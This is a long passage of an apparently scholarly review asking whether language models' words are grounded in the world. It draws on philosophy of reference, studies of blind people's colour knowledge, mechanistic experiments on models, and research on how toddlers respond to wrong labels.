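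This is surprising if blind people learn about appearance mainly by remembering what others tell them. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, and a remark like "elephants are grey" conveys it directly. The blind participants' mistakes suggested that they mostly inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For example, a bat is a mammal, so it probably has fur, but it flies, so it is probably shaped like a bird. Colour is harder to infer this way, since knowing that an animal is a bear doesn't tell you whether it is white, brown or black.

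In a 2021 study by Kim, Bedny and two colleagues, blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups inferred that two bananas are more likely to have the same colour than two cars are, and they gave similar explanations, such as that a stop sign needs a particular colour to do its job while a car doesn't. Abdou and colleagues also cite a 2018 study in which people born blind showed a striking understanding of which colours are similar.

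Bedny and others found the same for words about light. Blind and sighted people both distinguished "glow" from "flash" by how bright and steady the light is. Such distinctions are probably easier to learn from talk than the colour of a particular fruit, because they affect how people use the words in many situations.

A person can learn a lot about colour and light without seeing, much of it by reasoning about what kind of thing an object is. Language models may rely more on the quantity of text they are trained on. Xu and colleagues note that a person would need about 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text, so the fact that bananas are yellow could appear in it many times.

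The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because blind people have other senses. A blind child learns the shape and texture of a dog by stroking it, and learns how far away the kitchen is by walking there. Blind people's knowledge of space is therefore weak evidence of what text alone can teach. Colour is the closest comparison, since touch and hearing don't reveal it. It was also the feature of particular animals on which blind and sighted people agreed least.

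## What would it mean for a model to lack grounding outside its training data?

Word statistics can put six colour names in the right order around a circle. But if the colours are evenly spaced, every distance would still be right if each name moved one place, so that "red" stood for orange, "orange" for yellow and so on. Counting mirror images, there are 12 ways to match the names to the colours that keep the distances right. Real colours are less evenly spaced, which narrows the choice. Even then, nothing in the pattern makes it about colours rather than six seats at a round table. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that matching structures are so easy to find that a match alone can't explain what a word or an internal state is about.

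People who say a model lacks grounding think that connecting a word to the thing it refers to takes something that training doesn't supply. They disagree about what that is.

### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, the philosophers' term for a mental state's being about something. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules that told him which characters to hand out in response to which others, going only by their shapes. If the rules are good enough, people outside will take his answers for a native speaker's, although he understands none of the characters. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand its symbols either, because it does nothing more with them than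 he does in the room.

Critics replied that Searle was only one part of the system, and that the whole system of person, rules and paper might understand Chinese. Searle answered that a person could memorise the rules, work entirely in their head, and still not understand Chinese. His answer isn't decisive, because following rules detailed enough for a conversation might produce an understanding that the person following them has no access to.

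Other critics wanted to put the computer in a robot with a camera and moving limbs. Searle said the camera would only send more symbols into the room. But the same objection could apply to brains, since nerves deliver only electrical pulses to them. Searle therefore needed brains to have some power that programs lack, but he couldn't say what it was.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad narrowed the question to symbols. He compared a computer's position to that of someone learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. If you look up "lamp", the definition uses the word for "light", which is defined using the word for "visible", which is defined using the word for "light" again. Harnad proposed tying the names of some basic categories to sensory representations and building the other names from those. Someone who knows horses and stripes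 by sight can then learn "zebra" from a description.

The strongest reply to the dictionary argument is that the words in a Chinese dictionary refer to things even if the reader doesn't know which things. A reader who copies out the entry for "lamp" has written something about lamps. The argument shows that the reader doesn't understand the words, not that the words refer to nothing.

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment closer to today's language models. As Coelho Mollo and Millière retell it, two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages without ever seeing what they describe. Then it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Its messages may look fine, but it doesn't know what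 words like "coconut" refer to.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked a question such as how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now often give plausible answers to such questions, so the argument no longer works as a prediction about performance. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore suppose that the octopus always succeeds, and ask whether its messages mean anything apart from what the castaways read into them. Even if its words did refer to coconuts, Bender and Koller would have a second objection, because they define meaning partly by what a speaker intends to communicate, and a system could use words that refer to things without intending to communicate anything.

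### Words that refer through other people

In the 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet one was talking about H₂O and the other about XYZ. Putnam also said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers can tell the two trees apart.

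Tyler Burge extended this to what people believe. Suppose a patient thinks that the arthritis in their knee has spread to their thigh. Arthritis is a disease of the joints, so the patient has a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some other ailment that can also occur in thighs. This is because the patient's word "arthritis" means what it means in their community.

If reference works this way, a model might inherit it from the people who wrote its training data. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes two arguments for this. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a model's inputs have a history of referring to things, so the inputs are more than bare strings. Koch argues that a model can inherit the referent of a name through the same kind of chain that links a modern speaker to Napoleon. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*,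 applies the Twin Earth thought experiment to machines. If text-only systems can refer at all, two physically identical ones, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, would refer to different liquids.

It is less clear whether a model can join such a chain. Koch builds on the philosopher Saul Kripke, who thought that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. If you hear "Napoleon" and decide to give the name to your aardvark, you have started a new chain. One can argue that training takes the place of this intention, since it adjusts the model to use each word as the writers of its training data did. A photocopier also preserves those writers' usage, but it only repeats their sentences, whereas a model produces sentences nobody has written and so can't simply pass on an author's meaning.

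In a 1981 book, Putnam considered a machine that could talk about apples but had no senses. He accepted that it had a causal link to apples through its makers, but thought the link was too weak for the machine's words to refer to apples, partly because it would go on talking in the same way if all the apples disappeared. A model whose training ended last year is in a similar position with respect to anything that has changed since. A person relying on an old newspaper is too, but unlike the model, the person can go and check what has changed.

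### Which kind of grounding counts?

Coelho Mollo and Millière think much of the confusion comes from the word "grounding", which researchers use for at least five things:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state with the thing itself | "Lamp" with lamps |
| Sensorimotor | A word with sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Lamp" with a stored view of one |
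| Relational | A word with other words | "Lamp" with "bulb" and "light" |
| Communicative | One speaker's use of a word with another's | Checking which lamp someone means |
| Epistemic | A word with stored facts | "Lamp" with an entry in a database |

They call their question the vector grounding problem, because language models compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, where older AI programs used symbols. They think only referential grounding can solve it. Linking "lamp" to a stored view of a lamp, as Harnad proposed, doesn't explain what makes that view a view of a lamp. Linking the word to other words, other speakers or databases leaves the same gap. They say words such as "and" may be an exception, because their meaning may lie entirely in how people reason with them. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that only referential grounding matters here but argues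 that the problem remains unsolved.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, an internal state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions:

- The state carries information about the thing through some causal chain, as smoke carries information about fire.
- Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information, and the system uses it accordingly.

The history of selection makes mistakes possible. Cells in the visual cortex were selected to detect edges, so they make a mistake when they respond to the edges of an illusory triangle in a drawing of three notched discs. Smoke from a stage machine isn't wrong about fire, because smoke was never selected to signal fires.

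A text-only model can meet the condition about information indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because a chain of testimony connects them to people who have. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a model as one more link in such chains.

The history of selection is harder to establish, because the basic training of a language model rewards only correct predictions of the next token. The argument for it relies mainly on preference tuning, a later stage in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred ones more likely. Suppose one answer says the midday sun in Sydney is in the north and another says it is in the south. If people prefer the first answer, which is true, the internal states that helped to produce it persist partly because of where the sun is.

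But judges choose what they believe. A panel of Europeans who had never thought about the southern hemisphere might choose south, and training would then select for south just as efficiently. Training rewards agreement with the judges, so it favors true answers only as reliably as they do. That may still be enough, since evolution also selects states that were accurate often enough, though not always.

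Grindrod, another philosopher, finds it odd that a fairly minor stage of training should decide whether a model's states are about anything, when that stage isn't what makes models so capable. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that capability and meaning are separate matters. They also argue, more tentatively, that in narrow domains, training a model to predict text can be enough to make its states about something. A model that predicts legal moves in a board game does better if it tracks the board, so training can select an internal state because it carries information about the board.

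Coelho Mollo and Millière's account has the awkward consequence that two identical networks can differ in whether they are grounded. Suppose an untrained network happened, by chance, to have exactly the same settings as a trained model. The two would give the same answers, and the same results under every probe and intervention. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained one has states about the world, though a little further training would start to give the other one some. If they are right, no test of what a model does or contains can establish grounding without knowledge of how the model was trained, and a model could lack grounding without being any less accurate.

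*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what value such grounding has if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that it isn't, since the cells that represent edges don't understand edges. A reader of their 2026 blog post objects that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers so that the controllers' internal states lead to the right result. The account may well imply that an oven's controller has states about temperature, but that is a problem only for someone who thinks anything with states that refer must have a mind.

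### Is a photograph a more direct link than a sentence?

When someone photographs a cup under a lamp, light from the cup enters the camera and sets the pixel values. If the lamp had been on the other side, the pixels would have been different, whatever the photographer believed. A sentence depends on the scene only through its writer. Someone who mistakes a fox in the garden for a dog will write "dog", but their camera will record a fox. The philosopher Kendall Walton drew a similar contrast in the 1980s.

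Photographs therefore give a model a more direct link to light and shape than text does. Coelho Mollo and Millière say this link is still indirect because people take the photographs, but they acknowledge that images may give more direct access to properties such as shape.

The direct link doesn't extend to words. The word "cat" is connected to a photograph through a caption written by a person or another AI model. Some training pictures, such as AI-made or computer-rendered ones, didn't come from a real scene.

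A causal link also doesn't determine what an internal state is about. A pixel's brightness depends on the paint, the angle of the surface and the lamp, so it carries some information about all three. The selection condition is supposed to determine which of them the state is about, but Coelho Mollo and Millière are doubtful that CLIP meets it. CLIP was trained only to match pictures with captions, and they see no clear pressure on it to track anything beyond what the matching required.

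This seems premature, at least for image generators. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model may track a game board because doing so helps it predict moves. Depth affects how a photograph looks, much as the state of the board determines which moves are legal. If training selected Stable Diffusion's depth representation because it lowered the error on pixels, the same argument should apply. But the experiments on Stable Diffusion can't show whether training selected for depth or for something that usually accompanies it, such as outlines. Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's states represent features that don't correspond to any human concept.

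### Is borrowed grounding enough?

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a question to claims about the world. On one route, a person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the other, a person puts the question to a model and interprets its output. The model's answer is sound if

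P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here h is the situation of the person asking, P_AI(h) is the set of claims in the model's answer, and P_human(h) is the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from the texts. The symbol ⊆ means that every claim in the first set is also in the second. Air Canada's chatbot failed this test when it invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers. It would have failed even if it had also given the real policy, because one unsupported claim is enough to fail the test.

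This standard consists of what people have written. If all the reliable texts shared a mistake, a model that repeated it would count as sound. People can also check the sentence "snow is white" by looking at snow, whereas a text-only model has only the ways in which people use the sentence. Floridi and colleagues conclude that any tracking of the world inside a model is parasitic on work that people have already done.

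Floridi and colleagues mostly agree with Coelho Mollo and Millière about the facts. A text-only model is connected to uranium through people who wrote about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is enough for the model's word "uranium" to refer to uranium, because most people are connected to it in a similar way. Floridi and colleagues say the model has inherited the results of grounding but lacks the capacity for it.

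The comparison with people holds for any single word but not for a whole vocabulary. Someone who has only read about uranium has handled other metals and felt heat, and can use that experience to make sense of the description. Harnad similarly objects that someone can gain grounding from words only if they already have some from direct experience. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model's complete dependence on human intermediaries is a substantial difference.

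Floridi and colleagues extend their argument to robots and to models that receive pictures. They say these systems still process only representations, such as image files and sensor data, and never the world itself. But the same argument would apply to people, because the visual cortex also receives only signals from the eye. The difference they see between robots and people seems to be experience, since they contrast sensor data with the "experiential access" that people have. Experience is a reasonable thing to care about, but requiring it makes grounding depend on consciousness, and none of the tests on image models provides evidence of that.

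Rhee's position lies between these two. Rhee thinks the usual picture of reference, a line from one word to one thing, is too simple, and instead describes a "referential profile", which includes the descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences and habits of correction that let people keep a conversation on the same thing. Someone who can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, and accepts correction about which one is being discussed, has much of the profile for both. A model can inherit parts of a profile from text, and training turns them into numerical relations that affect its output. Rhee calls the result derivative reference and doesn't think it amounts to understanding.

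This makes it possible to ask which parts are missing. A text-only model may have many of the inferences for "shadow", such as that shadows are long in the evening, but no perceptions. Some image generators have nearly the opposite problem, like the one that could light cats and dogs from either side but was mostly unaffected by the words "left" and "right".

### Does thought need the senses?

Critics of language models often argue that the models cannot genuinely think. Chalmers sets out their argument as two premises: language models have no senses, and genuine thought requires senses. To test the second premise, Chalmers asks whether there could be a "pure thinker" that had never sensed anything. The idea goes back to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created floating in the air, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs. Avicenna held that the man would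 still be aware of his own existence.

Chalmers sees no reason why a pure thinker couldn't judge that one plus one is two. Ruling this out would require showing that all thought depends on the senses or on the surroundings, but the evidence from psychology and the arguments of Putnam and Burge make a good case only that some thought does. If the pure thinker could also read and write, it could learn the words "Obama" or "water" from other people and use them to think about Obama or water. Chalmers claims only that a lack of senses doesn't rule out thought, not that any current model thinks.

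Chalmers expects the limits to be in understanding light and space. A thinker without senses couldn't fully grasp "red", and arguably couldn't grasp space as people perceive it. It could have a mathematical idea of space, including which points lie between which others, without knowing what it is like to look across a room. This fits the finding that text-only models contain rough maps but do worse on ratings that concern the senses.

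Giving a model pictures may not remove these limits. Chalmers distinguishes three meanings of "sensing": receiving input from outside, having sensory experience, and representing things in a picture-like form. A vision-language model certainly receives input, but Chalmers thinks it is far from obvious that it has sensory experience, and a full grasp of "red" might require such experience.

### How a word comes to depend on a described scene

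Some researchers have tried to observe grounding as it develops inside a model. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of conversations with young children. The transcripts include notes on what was happening, such as "takes book from mother".

The researchers gave every word two unrelated code numbers, one for the notes and one for speech. At the start, the model therefore treated "book" in a note and "book" in speech as being as different as "book" and "spoon". The researchers trained small language models from scratch on this text and tested them with 100 common nouns. In one test, a note mentions that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The test compares the probability the model assigns to "book" as the next spoken word with the probability it assigns when the note mentions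 a toy instead.

The measure is surprisal, which is high when the model gives a word a low probability P:

s = −log P

The grounding score is a word's average surprisal with the wrong object in the note minus its surprisal with the right one. If the model gives "book" a probability of 0.04 with the right note and 0.01 with each wrong note, the score is log(0.04/0.01), or about 1.4.

The score rose during training in Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and in a newer design called Mamba-2. It barely rose in an older design that compresses all its input into a running summary. At first, the words with the highest scores were mostly those that often appeared in both a note and nearby speech. As training continued, the frequency of these pairings explained less of the difference in scores between words, while the scores kept rising. So the models weren't just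 using how often words occur together, though everything they learned still came from such pairings.

Wu and colleagues also found a mechanism in the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. In the middle layers of a 12-layer Transformer, some heads carried information from the object in the note to the position where the model predicts the spoken word. Switching these heads off raised the surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it almost unchanged at 4.76.

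A second version used real photographs instead of the notes. For the mismatched cases, an image generator painted over the object. The effect was smaller but still there. Switching off the relevant heads raised the surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11.

This is good causal evidence that a model's choice of words can depend on its surroundings as described or pictured. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, though, the version with notes measures relational grounding, because somebody wrote the notes in words. Wu and colleagues say it can be viewed as a study of symbol binding, or how symbols connect to each other. The version with photographs measures a limited kind of sensorimotor grounding. Floridi and colleagues, who discuss the work, argue that in both versions the model connects one set of representations with another. Finding the attention heads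 that connect the word "book" with a patch of a photograph doesn't settle what makes the word or the patch about books.

### A child has inputs too

Everything a toddler knows about cats also came through the senses or from other people. If grounding "outside the training data" required some other kind of contact with cats, no child would have it. The phrase makes sense only as a claim about how a learner's inputs arise and what can correct them.

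A child can change what she sees next. When she pushes a lamp to the left, the shadow of a cup swings to the right, and she knows that she caused it. A collection of photographs shows lamps with shadows and beaches with sunshine, but it is harder to tell from photographs alone when moving one thing would change the other. Videos of other people moving lamps help, but the learner can't choose the experiment. The video model that turned blue balls into squares was trained only on red balls and blue squares. A person could have tested whether color affects shape by painting a ball blue and seeing that it stayed round.

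The feedback a model gets during training comes from its training data. The program compares each prediction with a real picture or sentence from that data, which it treats as correct. A child who reaches for a reflection in a mirror touches glass, regardless of what anyone has written about mirrors. The child also keeps getting this kind of correction throughout life, while most models' settings stay fixed once training ends.

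A child also has something at stake, since misjudging a step hurts. The philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn", and Floridi and colleagues likewise say that rewards and punishments mean nothing to a language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that grounding requires only that training selected for success, whether or not failure matters to the system.

Having something at stake seems to matter more for whether a system cares about being right than for whether its words refer. A bored pupil with no stake in uranium can still say something false about it. But this example doesn't show that the pupil could refer to anything if nothing had ever mattered to them, which would be harder to argue.

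### What a robot would change

Putting a language model in a robot may do little to ground its words. In SayCan, a system from 2022, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller carries them out. Whether the robot's actions succeed or fail never changes the language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the body does nothing to connect the model's words to what they refer to.

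They are more hopeful about systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which are trained on a combination of pictures, language and the robot's own movements. Some of these systems' internal states may persist because they help the robot act successfully. But robots often learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. The error then measures how far the robot's movement departs from a person's, and doesn't include whether the robot dropped a cup, for example, unless someone recorded that outcome too.

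Training by trial and error would make more of a difference. A robot arm relying on a version of Vision Banana trained on doubled distances would probably reach a metre for a cup 50 centimetres away, and miss. If the training rewarded successful grasps, the misses would adjust its settings towards the right movement, without anyone measuring the distance.

Something still has to register whether the arm has grasped the cup. If a pressure sensor in the gripper registers it, the correction comes from physical contact with the cup. If a person or another model judges the result from a video, the robot again depends partly on someone else's judgement. In a simulator, the correction depends on the programmers' version of a cup, including any mistakes about how slippery it is.

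Floridi and colleagues agree that training language models by trial and error in interactive environments improves the match between their words and actions in limited domains. They leave open whether a sufficiently rich connection between words and actions could ever count as grounding. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, such training plausibly already adds some grounding.

However, feedback from grasping corrects a robot's errors about distance much better than its errors about names. Suppose everyone who trained a robot had said "bowl" when they wanted a mug. The robot would bring a mug whenever they asked for a bowl, and every success would reinforce the wrong meaning of the word.

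## Would a toddler question a wrong label?

Like the robot, a toddler whose whole family called mugs "bowls" would learn to do the same. Whether anyone could expect her to object depends on how the label is wrong:

- Everyone around her calls cats "dogs". She has learned a language in which "dog" means cat, and there is no error to find unless she meets people who speak differently.
- One person calls a cat a "dog" while everyone else calls it a "cat". She has evidence against that person from the way the others talk.
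- The label implies something false. A child who hears that a whale is a fish may conclude that it can breathe under water. Counting how many people say "fish" won't reveal the mistake. Someone has to know, or find out, that whales come up for air.

She could also react in several ways. She might notice that something is wrong, which psychologists try to infer from where she looks. She might reject the label and not rely on it later. Or she might say that it is wrong. One reaction doesn't guarantee the others. For example, an employee may notice that their boss got a client's name wrong but say nothing.

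In most of the experiments, one or two speakers misname things familiar to the child. She has learned the usual names from months of hearing other people use them, so the experiments mainly test what she does when one speaker contradicts many earlier ones.

### Noticing a wrong name

*Social Inference May Guide Early Lexical Learning* (Tripp, Feldman and Idsardi, 2021) describes a 2003 experiment in which Melissa Koenig and Catharine Echols showed 16-month-olds slides of a chair, a duck, a cat, a ball and a shoe. An adult sat next to the infant and named each picture with "That's a …". The names were all correct in one condition and all wrong in the other, such as "shoe" for the cat. Infants who heard wrong names looked longer at the adult and at the parent whose lap they were sitting on.

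The infants didn't look significantly longer at a loudspeaker in the same place when it gave wrong names. Wrong names didn't make them look longer at a silent adult either, so they weren't simply turning to the nearest face when they heard something odd. They seem to expect people, but not loudspeakers, to get names right.

Tripp and colleagues turned this expectation into a model. The infant starts with a probability θ that a speaker knows the words, and assumes that speakers who know them never misname anything. A single wrong name then reduces the probability to zero, and the size of the surprise, in bits, is

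surprise = log₂(1 / (1 − θ))

If an infant is 80% sure that an adult knows the words but only 15% sure that a loudspeaker does, a wrong name carries 2.32 bits of surprise from the adult and 0.23 from the loudspeaker. This fits the looking times, but the researchers chose the starting probabilities, so the model shows only that infants could be judging the speaker's knowledge.

Infants can also detect a wrong name from memory. In *14‐month‐old infants detect a semantic mismatch when occluded objects are mislabeled*, Kampis, Askitis and colleagues report that 14-month-olds did so even when the object was out of sight.

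A child can notice that words don't match a scene without blaming the speaker. *Sixteen-month-olds can use language to update their expectations* describes an experiment in which 26 infants heard about an event hidden behind a screen. When the screen came away, they looked longer if the scene didn't match what they had heard. Apparently they had believed the description, so the scene surprised them. A longer look therefore shows that an infant has noticed a mismatch, but not whether she thinks the word or the thing is wrong.

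### Saying "no"

According to their parents, 64% of 16-month-olds learning English say "no". But one of the word's earliest uses is to refuse things, such as a bath, which isn't the same as disputing a fact.

Children seem to start denying that something is true at about age two. Pea (1982), in *Origins of verbal logic*, found that two- and three-year-olds could spontaneously correct false statements and affirm true ones. *Right and righteous* (2013) reports similar results from 104 children aged two to five. Even the youngest reliably rejected false statements, though children could call such a statement a "lie" only at a later age.

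But two-year-olds' grasp of "no" and "not" is still fragile. Reuter, Feiman and Snedeker (2018), in *Getting to No*, tested whether children understood negative sentences when the conversation made them natural. Three-year-olds did. Two-year-olds failed when negative and affirmative sentences came in random order, and succeeded only when all the affirmative sentences came before the negative ones. Working out what someone else's negative sentence means is probably harder than rejecting a wrong name, so this doesn't contradict Pea, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating a two-year-old's "no" as a considered judgement.

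### Learning from someone who gets names wrong

A child who hears someone call a ball a "dog" could ignore that label and also stop learning new words from that person. Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris tested this in *Trust in Testimony* (2004). Three- and four-year-olds watched one person name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. The two then gave different names for an unfamiliar object, such as "toma" and "mido". Children who could consistently say which speaker had been right or wrong tended to trust the accurate one about the new object.

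Some toddlers are selective too. In *Knowing How You Know*, children of about two and a half watched a woman play with a ball, a banana, a shoe, a tiger puppet and a pair of glasses. She used the right names for half the children and wrong ones for the others, saying things like "This is a dog! Look, a dog!" while holding the ball. The children learned new words from her only if she had used the right names.

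The children may have been confused or stopped listening after hearing five familiar things misnamed, rather than judging her unreliable. *24-Month-Olds' Selective Learning Is Not an All-or-None Phenomenon* gives some support to this explanation. Two-year-olds didn't learn new words from a speaker who had misnamed things, but they also learned less well from one who had only handled objects oddly, so they may have been avoiding strange people rather than false statements.

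The research on older children is also mixed. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* combines four studies with 374 children aged four to seven. The two speakers differed in how wrong they were, which is subtler than one being right and the other wrong. The children said which speaker was better, chose one to ask about something new, and chose whose answer to accept. Guessing would give 50% on each:

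| Age | Identified the more accurate speaker | Chose to ask that speaker | Accepted that speaker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49% | 51% | 46% |
| 5 | 62% | 59% | 50% |
| 6 | 77% | 68% | 58% |
| 7 | 88% | 80% | 59% |

The four-year-olds were guessing throughout, although earlier work had led the researchers to expect better. The seven-year-olds nearly always identified the more accurate speaker but accepted that speaker's answer only 59% of the time, so knowing that someone is less reliable is evidently a separate skill from rejecting what they say.

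*The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* (Banerjee and Gangopadhyay, 2026), published in October, found an even wider gap. Its 24 children, also aged four to seven, watched videos of one woman who named six familiar objects correctly and another who got all six wrong. Every child could say which woman had been accurate. Both women then taught made-up names for unfamiliar objects. Less than 30 seconds later, the children picked the right object for 61% of the accurate woman's words and 71% of the inaccurate woman's, where guessing would give 50%. Distrust would predict a lower score for the inaccurate woman's words.

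With so few children, the study could have missed a modest effect. The test also asked them only to "find the dep", which a child can do by remembering what someone said, without believing it. In 2009, Mark Sabbagh and Dana Shafman tested memory and belief separately, using a speaker who didn't know the names of things. Four- and five-year-olds remembered the speaker's label when asked "Which one did I say is the modi?", but when asked which one "is called" a modi, they tended to favour the word from a speaker who did know. So children can remember a dubious label and still have some doubt about it, which a memory test may miss.

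In another part of Banerjee and Gangopadhyay's experiment, the women gave made-up names to things like a ball or a cake. The children did no better than chance with either woman's words. Children tend to assume that a thing has only one name, so they may have been unable to reconcile the new name with the one they knew. But two-year-olds in a 2012 study by Sheila Krogh-Jespersen and Echols were more willing to accept a second name for a familiar object from a speaker who had been accurate than from one who had made mistakes or seemed not to know. They were tested right after the lesson and didn't have to choose between two competing names.

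### Believing the adult

The objects so far were easy to recognize, so an adult who called a ball a dog was plainly wrong or joking. Many real things are harder to identify, and young children often accept an adult's label for such a thing even when it looks to them like something else.

In 2007 Vikram Jaswal and Ellen Markman told 24-month-olds that an animal that looked like one familiar kind was really another. A second study did the same with artificial objects. The 56 children were receptive to the unexpected labels and drew inferences from them. A child who hears that a cat-like animal is a dog, and gives it a bone instead of milk, has changed her mind about what kind of animal it is, which goes beyond repeating a word.

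In another study, of 40 children of the same age, those with larger vocabularies were the most likely to accept the surprising labels, though they were also better at recognising unusual members of familiar categories. Perhaps they had learned more often than the others that appearances mislead. A penguin, for example, doesn't look much like a robin, and a child has to take someone's word that both are birds.

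Children also don't seem to be just playing along when they accept a surprising label. Ronfard, Lane and colleagues (2017) point to a 2009 experiment in which children passed such a label on to another adult who hadn't heard it, which is hard to explain as politeness to the first adult. They also note that children defer more readily when what they can see gives the label at least some support, although some accept labels that plainly don't fit.

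This explains much of the apparent conflict with the experiments on looking and denial. Koenig and Echols used wrong names for ordinary cats and shoes, whereas Jaswal and Markman asked children to reclassify things that could pass for something else. Believing an adult in the second case is usually sensible, but a false label would also do the most damage there, because the child has no obvious reason to doubt it.

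How much a wrong label misleads a toddler depends on whether she draws conclusions from it, and the evidence on that is divided. In *Inductive generalization with familiar categories*, three-year-olds made the inference that matched an object's category 60% of the time when they heard category labels and 59% when they didn't. For four-year-olds, labels raised the figure from 55% to 80%. The Association for Psychological Science's *To children (but not adults) a rose by any other name* describes another challenge to the idea that very young children treat labels as markers of a category. If they don't, a toddler told that a whale is a fish might learn only another word for whales. She would be less misled, but she would also make no false prediction that could expose the error.

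### When the wrong label comes first

A child can't compare a wrong label with the usual one if she has never heard the usual one. She might still doubt the wrong label later if she learns that the person who taught it to her is unreliable.

Jason Scofield and Douglas Behrend tested this in 2008. *Preschoolers retrospectively re-evaluate word meanings upon learning that their source was unreliable* recounts that only 10 of their 24 preschoolers revised a new word after its source proved inaccurate. Later experiments have been more favourable. According to *Knowing How You Know*, even toddlers re-evaluate such words. In *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, five-year-olds who had heard two speakers give different labels preferred, in retrospect, the one from the speaker who later turned out to name things correctly. (The other speaker called a baby a "car" and an apple a "house".)

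These children could distrust the speaker only because they knew the right names for babies and apples. Children can also compare what different speakers say. Tripp and colleagues describe a study in which four- and five-year-olds watched a group of strangers name unfamiliar objects, with one person disagreeing with the rest. The children later preferred new names from someone who had been in the majority. Trusting the majority helps a child catch one person's mistake, but it would also lead the child to accept a mistake that most people shared.

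### Do children test what they are told?

In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) distinguish transmission, which passes on what others think whether or not it is true, from truth-seeking, which checks ideas against the world and revises them. They argue that language and image models are a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that is very good at transmission but lacks children's capacity for truth-seeking. Children learn by transmission too, but they also explore, act and find out what happens.

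In one experiment, participants chose between a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent for holding a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The lid goes with coffee but doesn't help, while the pot could hold the cup. On problems like this, 42 children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85.2% of the time, and 30 adults did so 95.7% of the time. When asked which object went best with the usual tool, the children scored 88.4% and the adults 84.9%. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and an early Claude, were almost as good as people at matching objects that go together, but much worse at choosing the useful one.

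Another experiment used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up when a certain block or combination of blocks is on it. Because the word and the machine are made up, no one can rely on what they have heard before. Four-year-olds tried out blocks until they understood how the machine worked. The researchers then described the children's trials to language models in words, and the models struggled to identify which blocks were blickets.

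The models date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The blicket result also doesn't clearly show that acting is what matters. The language models failed even though they received the results of the children's own experiments, and programs that learn by trial and error struggled even though they could act. How the children interpreted the evidence may have set them apart at least as much as how they got it.

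Faucher, Mallon and colleagues objected more broadly that Gopnik's earlier work, which treats children's learning as the same process as science, neglects norms and social transmission. Yiu and colleagues do give transmission a large role, but the objection seems right about labels. No experiment on a cat can show that its name is "cat", because the name depends only on how people talk. A child can test how people talk by asking where the "dog" is and seeing which animal they point to. But if everyone in her family has swapped the words, the test will confirm what she already believes.

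A toddler can check some labels by acting on the object itself. If she hears that a wax pear is a pear, she can bite it, but she can't test the label "whale" that way and will have to rely on a book, an aquarium or another adult.

### Which labels, and at what age?

From about 14 to 16 months, toddlers seem to notice when a person gives the wrong name to a clear example of something they know well, such as a ball or a cat. From about two, many can also say that the name is wrong. There is reasonable evidence that two-year-olds learn less from a speaker who makes such mistakes, but the findings are inconsistent even among much older children. Children who do learn less may be confused rather than distrustful of the speaker.

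The claim shouldn't extend to names that everyone uses or to unclear examples, where two-year-olds often believe the adult. In the experiments, children accepted labels with false implications and sometimes reasoned from them. The experiments don't show toddlers discovering such errors on their own, and a child who has never seen a whale breathe has little evidence that it isn't a fish.

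## Would a model question a wrong label?

A toddler has usually heard "cat" from many people before one of them calls a cat a "dog". A model in training also gets many labels for the same kind of thing, so it can learn the right word even when a lot of the labels are wrong, possibly without detecting the errors. A model that does detect a wrong label may still use it, or may reject it without mentioning the error.

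### How many labels can be wrong?

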